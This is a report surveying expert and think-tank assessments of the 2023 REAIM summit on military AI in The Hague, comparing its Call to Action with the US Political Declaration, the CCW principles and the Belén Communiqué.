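# Expert and think-tank assessments of the REAIM 2023 summit on military AI

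## What the 2023 summit was and what it produced

The summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organised it, with South Korea as co-host. It was the first international summit devoted entirely to military uses of AI, according to Boulanin's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*. It closed with a Call to Action, a non-binding text of 25 points that 57 governments endorsed, including those of the United States and China. On the same day the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Later REAIM summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain,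 in 2026.

Experts have disagreed about the summit ever since, partly over terminology. In this report, "autonomous weapons" means weapon systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most people in the field use a similar definition, but states have never agreed on one. Boulanin reports that China and Russia opposed similar wording when the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons proposed it in May 2023.

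The military sense of "responsible AI" goes back to the US Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. In 2020 the department adopted five principles for responsible AI (responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability), and NATO adopted a similar set a year later. Under this approach, armed forces may use AI, and governance is meant to keep that use lawful and safe through principles, testing, training and human accountability. There is disagreement over how much more the term requires. Many states and campaign groups reject the approach and want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

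A treaty, or a protocol added to one, creates legal obligations for the states that join it. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and it need not be law. Duke University's commentary *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), published two days after the summit, urged Washington to make clear which of its recommended practices international law already requires and which are "simply policy-driven norms".

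### Why the Netherlands convened it

The summit grew out of a motion in the lower house of the Dutch parliament that does not mention AI. *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s.* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019) called on the government to work with like-minded countries towards a treaty, or other binding international rules, on new weapons with the potential for mass destruction.

AI became the focus two and a half years later, in October 2021, when the then foreign minister, Ben Knapen, reported to parliament on the motion in a letter, *Voortgang uitvoering motie Koopmans* (Rijksoverheid, 2021). Knapen wrote that the government planned a conference for late 2022 and would concentrate on AI because it was among the most disruptive technologies and had many military uses. Parliament had asked for binding rules, but Knapen now sought only a concrete step by the participants towards international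 agreements on "normative frameworks", on the basis of existing law.

The Dutch government says the summit carried out the 2019 motion. Several accounts instead trace it to a 2021 parliamentary decision, which is slightly wrong. Courthouse News mentioned a 2021 letter from the Dutch parliament, and Boulanin, citing that report, described the letter as a decision. The letter, from October 2021, was actually sent by the minister to parliament.

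Before the summit, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since the mid-2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. States in these talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. The talks produced 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019, but little after that. According to the *American Journal of International Law* article, a clear majority of the participating states wanted a binding instrument, but the United States and others opposed one, and the group could not agree even on definitions. In 2022 it discussed a two-tier scheme that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but failed to find enough common ground.

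The CCW talks were also narrow, because their mandate covers autonomous weapons and most military uses of AI are in intelligence analysis, decision support, logistics, maintenance or cyber defence. The Dutch government cited this wider range of uses as its reason for a new forum. In a June 2023 letter in the Tweede Kamer (lower house) dossier *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the foreign and defence ministers said that REAIM was broader than the CCW mandate and was not an alternative venue for formal talks or decisions on autonomous weapons.

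In a written question, Hammelburg, a member of parliament, asked why the government had not used the summit to seek a political commitment to prohibit fully autonomous weapons (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Wopke Hoekstra and Kajsa Ollongren, the foreign and defence ministers, replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach, which would in time contribute to stronger regulation. They saw only limited support for negotiating on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, to which all the major military powers belong, and said a treaty without those powers might not work. *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2023), an internal foreign ministry memo, makes the same point more bluntly, saying that binding agreements make sense only if enough countries support them. Its title refers to the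 completion of the 2019 motion, which had requested binding rules.

The organisers' aims were modest, which matters when judging whether the summit succeeded. The Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023* lists three, none of which required any rules: to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda, to mobilise a wide group of participants to contribute to concrete next steps, and to increase knowledge by sharing experience and good practice.

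### Two tracks, and who came

The programme ran on two tracks, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published the following month. On the public track, universities, companies, institutes and other outside bodies organised panels over both days. Just Security counted about 25 of these, while the ministers' letter of June 2023 gives a figure of more than 45 break-out sessions, perhaps using a wider definition. Subjects included bias in data, human–machine teaming, autonomous weapons, drone swarms, space, and AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The summit also had an academic forum, a simulation game for master's students and a "Responsible Innovation Hub" where companies demonstrated their products alongside the panels.

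The other track was a closed meeting of governments on the second day. Eighty states took part, many represented by ministers. Experts at the summit could sit in on the panels, but the government meeting was the part that concerned the political commitments.

Sources differ on the total attendance. The Dutch government reported some 2,000 delegates in a news item after the summit, and ministers repeated that figure to parliament, adding that participants came from more than 100 countries. Boulanin gives 2,500, citing the same news item and a post on the summit's Twitter account. The lower figure has more official support. By either count, the summit was far larger than the CCW talks, which Boulanin estimates usually draw around 200 people, mostly from governments.

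Russia was absent because the organisers had not invited it. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but declined to endorse the Call to Action. Israel and Austria are also missing from the list of endorsers.

The best figure for the number of endorsers is 57, based on the official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023), which includes Palestine. That leaves 23 of the 80 governments at the summit that did not endorse. Foreign minister Hoekstra (2023) gave a higher figure in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, saying that "more than 60 countries" had already endorsed. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* carried the same number, while Courthouse News and Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) wrote 60. Ministers later lowered the figure to "almost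 60" in April and "more than 50" in June, when they referred parliament to the list. Boulanin reports that the organisers counted states as endorsers unless they actively opted out, so a few may have opted out after Hoekstra spoke, though that is a guess.

The list includes some supporters of a treaty and omits others. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile jointly proposed that the CCW open negotiations on a binding instrument for autonomous weapons. Chile is on the 2023 list, but Austria and Brazil are not.

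### The two texts and the Global Commission

The REAIM Call to Action is addressed to governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations. After a short preamble, its first 16 points record shared views. Endorsers accept that military AI has benefits, possibly including less harm to civilians, and that nobody can fully foresee its consequences. They see danger both in adopting it too late and in adopting it too early without enough testing. They pledge to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, and they affirm the need for safeguards, human oversight, sound data and trained personnel. The last nine points contain the call itself. Endorsers commit to continuing a global dialogue that includes companies, academia and civil society. They invite states to build knowledge, exchange good practice and write national strategies on responsible military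 AI. They also support further research and ask companies to promote responsible use. The text sets no deadlines, provides for no reporting or verification, and does not mention autonomous weapons.

The American declaration (U.S. Department of State, 2023) is addressed to states alone and is much more specific. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* printed all 12 guidelines. States should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that they use military AI only in line with international law, and should keep humans in control of every action critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons. States should adopt and publish principles for responsible use, and their personnel should exercise appropriate care and human judgment. States should also minimise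 unintended bias, develop systems by auditable methods, give each system an explicit and well-defined use, and test it throughout its life, with extra monitoring for systems that continue to learn. Those who use AI, or approve its use, should be trained to understand its limits. Systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people should be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. States should continue to discuss these issues, including exports.

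The declaration is not legally binding. In February 2023 it was a US document, though Boulanin notes that a few other countries had helped to work on it. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented it in The Hague as the possible start of a process, open to comments from others. The United States had still announced no endorsing states in October 2023. The first endorsements came in November and were for a revised text that merged the 12 guidelines into 10 and dropped the one on nuclear weapons.

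Neither document refers to the other. Just Security called their relationship "unclear" at the time, but said the parallel initiatives might reinforce each other. A state could endorse either one without the other, and China endorsed only the Call.

Many American assessments that seem to be about the summit are really about the declaration, so their praise or blame does not necessarily apply to the Call. The Duke commentary is one example. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) came out on the summit's last day but is about the American plan. Two pieces in Lawfare, a widely read site on law and national security, follow the same pattern. *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, is about turning the declaration into a commitment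 among allies. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, gives the Call a few sentences and spends the rest of the article on the declaration. Kahn classes the declaration as a confidence-building measure, meaning a step, such as sharing information, that lowers the risk of states misreading one another. Kahn also writes that the declaration "was first adopted" at the summit, which makes it sound like a joint outcome.

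A similar mix-up surrounds the Global Commission, an expert body on responsible military AI that Hoekstra announced at the summit. According to the Dutch news item, its tasks were to raise awareness, clarify how to define military AI, work out how states can develop and use it responsibly, and set out the conditions for governing it effectively. Boulanin calls its creation the key element of the Call to Action, but the Call's text never mentions it. The passage Boulanin quotes comes from the Dutch news item, where the commission has its own section, and the ministers' June letter lists it as a separate result. This was therefore a Dutch initiative, and the 57 endorsers of the Call did not sign up to it. The commission published its report in September 2025.

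Some experts think the summit began to build international norms for a field that had almost none, while others think it drew attention away from the binding rules on autonomous weapons that most states in the CCW talks wanted. They also disagree about how much it mattered that the United States and China endorsed the same text. Another disagreement is whether "responsible AI", the phrase in the summit's title, is a useful frame for governing the technology or takes for granted the military use that should be under discussion.

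## What experts who attended the summit reported

Researchers who attended the summit in The Hague wrote the first assessments, most of which appeared within weeks. They knew who had spoken, what the panels had discussed and how audiences had reacted, though none of them saw the whole event because sessions ran in parallel. Governments met behind closed doors to draft the Call to Action, so the researchers depended more on what delegates told them about that process. They also could not know what governments would do later. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome document at the third summit, in February 2026.

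Many of the authors had also organised or spoken at sessions, so they had some stake in the event.

### A wider debate, organised mostly from the West

Tobias Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin, who wrote the Just Security article of March 2023, were among the most positive. They worked at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which already had a project on responsible military AI. In *Responsible AI Symposium*, Vestner wrote that the project aimed to clarify how policies on responsible military AI relate to international law. GCSP's *The Geneva Process on AI Principles* mentions the Just Security article as part of that work. The two were not neutral on whether the subject deserved a summit, though GCSP's reprint of the article carries the usual disclaimer that the views are their own.

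They credited the summit with broadening a debate that had focused on autonomous weapons. By their account, the panels spent most time on human–machine teaming and on "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must keep real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. *The REAIM Summit*, from RSIS, which also organised sessions, lists similar main topics: human–machine interaction, the level of human control, trustworthiness, transparency and accountability. Autonomous weapons stayed on the programme. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Amnesty International presented their positions on them, although the Call itself leaves them out.

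Vestner and François-Blouin also thought the summit had spread the idea of responsible AI beyond the United States and NATO, where most discussion of it had taken place. The evidence for this is thinner, because a government can send a minister to a conference and endorse a general text without adopting the idea. Vestner and François-Blouin did not know whether China would help define responsible AI or look for another way to regulate military AI, or whether states that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons would see the initiative as a help or a threat.

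Vestner and François-Blouin had a reservation that Western states and their partners were largely driving the issue, which they concluded from the nationalities of the session organisers and prominent figures at the conference. There were exceptions, as South Korea was co-host and RSIS held a panel on military AI in different regions and a workshop for policymakers. Still, Vestner and François-Blouin expected the positions of other states to decide how far the process would go.

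They also gave a mixed account of industry. They wrote that some companies tried to deal with the ethical problems openly, and cited the Future Combat Air System, Europe's largest defence project, which had set up an expert commission on the responsible use of technology and included civil society in the discussion. Other companies, which the article does not name, appeared to them to produce and sell without much transparency or concern for ethical dilemmas.

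At the end, they suggested that the new agenda might lead to industry standards, national regulations and eventually politically or legally binding instruments. This was a forecast, and what they had seen in The Hague could provide little evidence for it.

### The organisers' aims and the complaints

Looking back on 2023 in the SIPRI yearbook, Boulanin judged that the summit had largely achieved its organisers' aims. SIPRI ran two sessions at the summit, and Boulanin chaired the one on AI in nuclear forces, which the institute held jointly with the Swiss foreign ministry. *GC REAIM World Map*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), later named Boulanin in connection with the Global Commission.

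The judgment is fair as far as the political agenda goes. The summit drew ministers and at least ten times as many people as a typical CCW meeting. Boulanin also thought that the format was better suited to exchanging information than that of a traditional arms control meeting, and that states had discussed transparency, interpretability and bias in machine learning in technical depth. It is harder to say that the summit met its aim of getting participants to contribute to "concrete next steps". The most concrete step Boulanin mentions is the Global Commission, which still had no announced members or programme at the end of 2023.

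Boulanin then lists several criticisms, attributing them in a footnote to personal observation at the summit. Some participants, mostly from civil society, felt that the event focused too much on the military benefits of AI. They objected to arms companies displaying their products, which they thought sent the wrong signal and made military AI look legitimate. Others complained that the Call described military AI very positively and avoided autonomous weapons. For this complaint, Boulanin cites Guangyu Qiao-Franco's post *Has REAIM "re-aimed" AI applications in the military domain?*, published on 24 February 2023, eight days after the summit, on the website of AutoNorms, a European research project on autonomous weapons and norms. Boulanin also cites Qiao-Franco for the charge that the Call added nothing to the CCW's 2019 principles.

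Not everyone at the summit noticed a positive tone. Daphné Richemond-Barak and Larry Lewis, who ran a session on using AI to protect civilians, wrote in *Prioritizing Humanitarian AI as part of “Responsible AI”*, published by Articles of War, that risks tended to dominate the conversation. They said speakers mostly mentioned civilians as the people who would be harmed when biased systems went wrong. They had come to argue for the benefits of AI, so they were likely to notice when others did not, just as campaigners were likely to notice the company stands. Both impressions can be right, because the complaints Boulanin heard were about the framing, the displays and the Call, while Richemond-Barak and Lewis were describing the discussion.

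According to Boulanin, state representatives complained that only a small group of mainly Western states had worked on the Call, and that the final text circulated too late for some governments to study it properly. The opt-out rule for endorsement made this worse. Just Security describes more open preparations, in which the Netherlands presented a roadmap at the UN General Assembly in 2022 and then held regional consultations, exchanges with industry and an expert workshop. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can consult widely about themes and still write the text with a few close partners.

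Boulanin does not name the drafters or the states that complained, so the charge is hard to check. It gains some support from South Korea's announcement in December 2023 that it would hold regional consultations before its own summit to make the process more inclusive. Boulanin read this as a sign that the South Koreans had taken notice of some of the criticism.

### The dispute over "responsible AI"

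Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher on the AutoNorms project at the University of Southern Denmark, objected to the phrase "responsible AI" in the summit's title. Nadibaidze had been a panellist at a session called "Realities of Algorithmic Warfare", which led to the article *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, published by Opinio Juris in March 2023.

Nadibaidze argues that everyone at the summit agreed that armed forces should use AI responsibly, but they did not agree on what this means. Each state can therefore choose a definition of responsible use that suits it. A state with its own definition will find it natural to respond with a national code of conduct or a political declaration, and common rules start to look unnecessary. Nadibaidze sees a risk that this will weaken the pressure for binding law and let governments that never wanted a treaty look as though they are doing something,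 but does not claim that this had already happened.

Hardly anyone disputes that the term lacks an agreed meaning. Nadibaidze quotes an earlier remark by Boulanin and Dustin Lewis that the concept seemed "more or less an empty shell". Vestner and François-Blouin, who liked the concept, also found participants divided over it. A year and a half later, the Carnegie Council (2024), an ethics institute in New York, still called it contested.

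The term "responsible AI" has some meaning for the few countries that have written their own guidance, among them the United States and the United Kingdom, but there is no shared guidance. Nadibaidze starts from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum's view that responsible AI is about the responsibility of the people who develop a system, never that of the machine. This view identifies who is responsible but not what they have to do. Bode and Nadibaidze (2024), in *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*, later called the term a "floating signifier", meaning a phrase that people fill with whatever meaning serves their interests. They admitted that it is hard to define, even for civilian uses.

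Nadibaidze reports that many officials at the summit repeatedly suggested that only some states' military AI was responsible and that everyone else's was bound to be irresponsible, but does not name the officials. Governments have defined new terms to suit themselves before. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025) cites the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when counterterrorism policies introduced terms such as "anticipatory self-defence" to reshape the law on the use of force. This precedent shows that it can happen, but not that it has happened with AI.

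Boulanin's account of the CCW talks in May 2023 provides better evidence. The chair's draft asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons were sufficiently predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The strongest objections came from states that had already adopted similar principles at home, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. They argued that the words had no basis in international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. This is close to what Nadibaidze feared, because these states accepted such principles in national policy but opposed them in a common text. But Russia and Israel wanted the same words deleted for the same reason, so a state can resist common rules without a responsible AI policy to cite.

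Nadibaidze cites a survey of the audience at the "Realities of Algorithmic Warfare" session as evidence that many stakeholders think voluntary national codes of conduct or guides to best practice are the best way to regulate military AI. The article presents the results as a chart, and its text gives no percentages, question wording or number of respondents. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, the Utrecht University group that co-hosted the session, counted more than 300 people in the room, including politicians, academics, campaigners and defence ministry staff. They had chosen to come and did not speak for their governments. More importantly, the survey does not show that the phrase "responsible AI" led people to prefer voluntary codes, and several governments had opposed a treaty for years before the phrase became common.

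Such polls also depend on what the audience has just heard. Richemond-Barak and Lewis polled their own session after presenting evidence that AI can reduce civilian harm in war, and almost everyone agreed that it can. They had no time to present evidence that AI can help to end conflicts and keep the peace, and 60% disagreed with that statement. They concluded that their evidence had been persuasive, but they report no earlier poll to compare with, so people may have found the statement about peace less believable to begin with.

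The claim that pressure for binding law weakens has the least support. The CCW talks stalled after 2019, well before the summit, and Nadibaidze's own article describes a push for a treaty that was gaining strength. A week after the summit, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. By the UN's count, that is every state in the region, so it includes Chile, which had just endorsed the Call. The CCW experts' meeting in March 2023 was more constructive than usual. The article also treats the Call as an example of unilateral action, which is an odd description of a jointly endorsed text, although the Call does encourage states to write national strategies.

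Two other speakers whom Nadibaidze cites raised different objections, which a better definition might not resolve. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, said that responsible AI had to go beyond abstract ideas and include deciding when not to use AI at all, especially in matters of life and death. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, asked whether armed forces would in fact use AI responsibly, and said that if they will not, governments need to consider binding international rules. Nadibaidze thinks the evidence so far suggests that they will not, at least in the near future. Just Security gives a similar account of Russell's doubts, so they are reported in both a sympathetic source and a critical one.

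Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the Swedish arms company Saab, told a plenary session that governments should give more guidance on accountability because international humanitarian law is "not precise enough".

Defenders of the term reply that its breadth was useful because it gave governments something to discuss besides autonomous weapons, on which they had been deadlocked for years, and asked little enough of them that many could sign up. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the REAIM summits and the US declaration with drawing much more international attention to military AI and moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons, but notes that neither is a universal process. Bode and Nadibaidze accept part of this. They argue that most military AI will work alongside people rather than replace them, and that a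 debate confined to autonomous weapons misses the problems this causes. They think these problems deserve the kind of discussion REAIM offers, with many sorts of participants. China's behaviour also fits the defenders' case. It endorsed the vague Call in February and opposed the chair's definition of autonomous weapons in May, so a more exact text in The Hague would probably have had fewer endorsers.

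The defenders also say that the term moved the debate on to implementation. Vestner and François-Blouin heard less in The Hague about concepts and more about how to put principles into practice, with the United States, NATO and UNIDIR describing their own experience. Bode and Nadibaidze recalled that most people at the summit agreed on being responsible but not on how to achieve it. Both accounts may be accurate, because the United States and NATO already had principles and could talk about applying them, while only a few states had published anything similar by then. Most governments that endorsed the Call had no principles of their own to implement.

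## What readings of the summit's documents concluded

Most experts who assessed the summit from its documents found the Call to Action vague. They disagreed over whether a vague text with many endorsers is a step towards firmer rules or a way to avoid them. Readers can narrow this disagreement by checking what a government would have to do to break each paragraph.

### What it would take to break the Call

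Most of the paragraphs in the REAIM Call record opinions, so no government could break them. Seven of the 25 begin with "We recognise". In paragraph 3, for example, the endorsers state that they cannot fully foresee what military AI will bring. A government could contradict that paragraph only by claiming to foresee the effects fully.

Paragraph 6 of the Call comes closest to a commitment. In it, the endorsers "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use military AI. A government would break this promise if it made no effort, or if it ruled that nobody answers for what a system does. But the promise is only to try, and it leaves open which people are responsible and how much they must know or control. The word "weapon" does not appear in the Call. A state could field a weapon that picks its own targets and still keep the promise by naming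 the officer who switched it on as the responsible human.

Under paragraph 10, which is more detailed, militaries should have adequate checks on data protection and data quality from the early design phase, including for training data. An army would fall short of this if it trained a targeting model on unchecked records, and of paragraph 13 if its operators did not understand the model's limits. But outsiders would rarely find out, and each government decides for itself what counts as "adequate".

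In paragraph 17, the endorsers are "committed" to continuing the global dialogue. This is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see whether a government stops attending.

In paragraph 19 the endorsers "invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles". The states they are inviting are mainly themselves, and a government that never writes a strategy has not broken a commitment. In most of the other closing paragraphs, the endorsers welcome, support or encourage what others do.

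Boulanin reported the criticism that the Call added nothing to the 11 principles agreed in the CCW talks in 2019. The 2019 text is firmer on human responsibility. SIPRI quotes it as "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* (2019) also lists the principle that international humanitarian law applies to all weapons systems. The 2019 principles were adopted by consensus, so they also had the support of Russia, India and Israel. The Call is broader in scope, however, because the principles concern only weapons.

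### What the critics found missing

In *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a commentary for RSIS, Wichuta Teeratanabodee (2023) described the Call as a significant effort but thought that inviting states to write strategies was too weak a response to such an urgent problem. Teeratanabodee proposed that each government supporting the Call draw up a roadmap for its country or region, and that the second summit check their progress. This would not have required a treaty, but it would have turned paragraph 19 into a commitment that governments could fail to meet.

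Teeratanabodee also objected that the Call treats all military AI alike, although a logistics system and a "killer robot" pose very different dangers to civilians and need different rules. The text supports this objection, because the endorsers recognise in paragraph 7 a need to assess the risks of different applications, but no paragraph sorts those applications or sets a stricter standard for any of them. A third complaint, that companies and civil society had no part in the drafting, resembles what some states said about their own exclusion.

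RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) judged that the second summit's document improved on the Call but would achieve little unless governments committed resources to it.

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 200 non-governmental organisations, wanted a treaty and judged the Call and the US declaration by that standard. Its *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) describes both texts as vague and incoherent, and says they work against the growing momentum towards negotiations. It adds that both came out at the closing ceremony, too late for participants to discuss them.

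The campaign objected in detail only to the declaration. It found no ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or on weapons that target people, and no limits on where, how long or with how much force a system may operate. It also called the declaration a step back from the United States' own position. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had jointly proposed in the UN talks that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

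That comparison describes the declaration's text fairly but US policy less fairly. In May 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, the United States and six other countries submitted draft articles covering prohibited weapons to the CCW talks. The declaration had therefore not replaced the earlier position, although the draft articles were based on existing law and the United States still opposed a binding agreement.

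Press coverage confused the Call with the American declaration. Gizmodo reported that rights groups had found the summit's results "feeble", but Stop Killer Robots' headline applied that word to the declaration. The Australian group SafeGround called the whole summit a "missed opportunity". At the third summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) judged the Call more plainly, pointing out that neither it nor its 2024 successor contained binding rules or recommended new legal safeguards.

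Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, also writing only about the declaration, called its principles commendable but hard to enforce. Klare wrote that any state, including the United States, could therefore endorse them, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity". This criticism applies less well to the Call, which contains little that a state could violate.

Even for the declaration, Klare's claim is a little too strong, because some of the 12 guidelines repeat existing law. The international lawyer Michael Schmitt made this point in an email quoted in the Duke University commentary. He wrote that states must already review new weapons, and that a commander who brings a destructive AI system into battle must already have an appropriate understanding of how it is likely to behave. A state that ignored those duties would break the law, whatever the status of the declaration.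 Klare's claim holds up better for guidelines that are mainly policy, such as publishing principles or using auditable methods.

### The Belén Communiqué

A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica issued the Belén Communiqué, the kind of text that the campaigners wanted. The states agreed to work together for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" with prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons, and called it "paramount" to maintain meaningful human control. They left open where to hold the negotiations, mentioning other multilateral forums besides the CCW. Andorra, Portugal and Spain endorsed the Communiqué the following month, according to Opinio Juris.

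Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, compares the Communiqué with the texts from The Hague. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, so this is not an independent second opinion. Docherty and Wareham argue that the Dutch and American texts accept autonomous weapons as long as they comply with existing law, processes and ethical principles, and that this could encourage more investment in them. The American declaration expressly covers weapons, but they infer the Call's position from what it leaves out.

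A breach of the Communiqué would be easier to identify than a breach of the Call, since a signatory that voted against opening negotiations would plainly be breaking it. But the Communiqué is not binding either, and it does not restrict what the signatories' own armed forces may build or buy in the meantime. The signatories also had less to give up. Docherty and Wareham name ten countries that are investing heavily in such weapons, and none of them is in Latin America or the Caribbean. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, finds more generally that states more capable of deploying these systems tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

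### The case for starting with norms

Michael Depp of CNAS answered the campaigners in Lawfare in April 2023. Depp was defending the US declaration and said only that the Call "covered much less ground". Depp argued that treaty talks had already stalled because the United States, Russia and China, the three states a treaty would most need, had blocked them. Depp also argued that agreed norms would not rule out a treaty and could become a blueprint for one. In the meantime, they could keep up better with the technology and would probably restrain bad behaviour more effectively. Depp saw the declaration's broad wording as a strength because it made it easy for many countries to agree.

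The argument is stronger coming from an outside analyst than it would be from the US government, which helped cause the deadlock. Depp gives no example of loose norms growing into a treaty, but human rights law is one. *Architecture Without an Architect?* attributes the rise of human rights norms in large part to a deliberate decision to begin with commitments that had wide participation but little depth. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding, and the two covenants that turned much of it into law followed in 1966.

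That precedent helps the US declaration more than the Call. The Universal Declaration named specific rights, which later negotiators could write into law, and the US declaration names specific practices, such as testing a system throughout its life. The Call has few such provisions. But in the spring of 2023 the US declaration had only one adherent, and Depp warned that it could "die on the vine" unless Washington won over its allies.

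In January 2024 Lauren Kahn made a different case for the declaration, also in Lawfare. Kahn credits the Call with attracting support and covering more than autonomous weapons, but finds no "substantial new measures or guidelines" in it. Kahn defends the declaration, which by then had 49 endorsers, as the most comprehensive confidence-building measure that states had agreed on for military AI. Kahn argues that such measures worked in the Cold War because there were many of them and each dealt with part of the same problem. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and accepted in 1975 that states should announce major troop movements in advance. Kahn therefore wants further steps, including a separate commitment by the nuclear powers to replace the dropped guideline on nuclear weapons.

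The comparison with Cold War measures makes the declaration look stronger than it is. During the Cold War, a rival could see whether a ship kept its distance or whether a warning came before an exercise. Most of the declaration's practices take place inside laboratories and ministries, where rivals can't easily see them, and Kahn accepts that states still need a way to measure progress. The Cold War measures were also between adversaries. China endorsed the Call, which contains no such measures, but did not join the declaration, which comes closer to containing them.

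### The worry that the declaration goes too far

In the Duke University commentary, Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general and military lawyer, considered the declaration a useful start but feared that it might restrict the United States too much. He argued that twenty years of fighting insurgents had accustomed soldiers and the public to rules of engagement much tighter than the law requires. If the United States applied similar limits to AI, he thought, its commanders could be at a disadvantage in a large war against an enemy that used AI without them.

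Dunlap opposed a treaty, arguing that a ban on one technology encourages scientists to find lawful alternatives that may be just as destructive, and that it could rule out AI weapons that would spare civilians. He also saw a drafting problem in the original guideline on nuclear weapons. The United States might seem to suggest that other weapons do not need human control by asking for it only over nuclear decisions.

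Depp replied that developers have to build in such practices from the start, and that a biased or unpredictable weapon is of little use. This argument holds for testing and reliability, where safety and military value mostly go together. It does not answer Dunlap's objection to rules that reduce military effectiveness, such as a requirement for human judgment that slows decisions against an enemy whose systems act without it.

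Dunlap and Depp do agree that a non-binding text can change what armed forces do, which is exactly what Klare doubted.

### A comparison of 13 texts

The most systematic reading is *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), by Tim Sweijs and Sofia Romansky of HCSS. They compared seven documents on military AI, including the Call, the declaration, the Belén Communiqué and the CCW principles, with six on AI in general.

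One reading of the summit's documents uses the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's account of how norms spread. In the first stage, promoters propose a norm and frame it in a particular way. If enough important states accept it, others follow in a cascade. In the last stage, states internalise the norm, so that it becomes part of their values, interests and behaviour. The process is not always orderly, and some states only signal support, for their reputation or a place in the discussion, and change nothing. The Call fits better in the first stage than in the cascade, despite its 57 endorsers, because it contains so little that states could adopt as a rule.

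Sweijs and Romansky sorted the contents of the 13 texts into seven focus areas. They rated how much attention each text gives each area as low, medium or high, based on the area's share of the words and the amount of detail. For example, they rated the declaration low on international law, which takes up one of the ten points in its revised version, and the CCW principles high, since four of their 11 points cover it.

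They also put each focus area to three tests. Adoptability is whether the states that matter are likely to agree to a norm, given their interests and values. Verifiability is whether others can establish that a state complies, and enforceability is whether anyone can make it comply. Sweijs and Romansky give these ratings:

| Focus area | Adoptability | Verifiability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
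| Accordance with international law | High | Low to medium | Low |
| Responsibility and accountability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability and traceability | Medium | Low, potentially high | Low, potentially high |
| Bias and harm mitigation | High | High, once prevention has failed | High, through international law |
| Reliability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Governability (people can step in and switch a system off) | Low | Medium | Low |
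| Exchange of practices | Low | Medium | Low |

Sweijs and Romansky rate focus areas, so the Call has no overall grade for enforceability. But they name it as one of the texts that most stress the exchange of practices. That focus area shares the lowest ratings with governability, a prominent theme of the US declaration. They rate the exchange of practices low on adoptability even though 57 governments had endorsed the Call. Endorsing exchange is much easier than sharing military information with a rival. They expect real exchanges to take place within blocs, and cite the AUKUS pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

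Sweijs and Romansky describe their method as "admittedly rough". Counting words measures how much attention a subject gets, not how firmly states commit to it. By that measure, the Call's many lines about sharing lessons outweigh the single sentence in paragraph 6. Some ratings also seem inconsistent with the paper's discussion. Responsibility, for instance, gets a medium mark for both verifiability and enforceability, although Sweijs and Romansky call both difficult.

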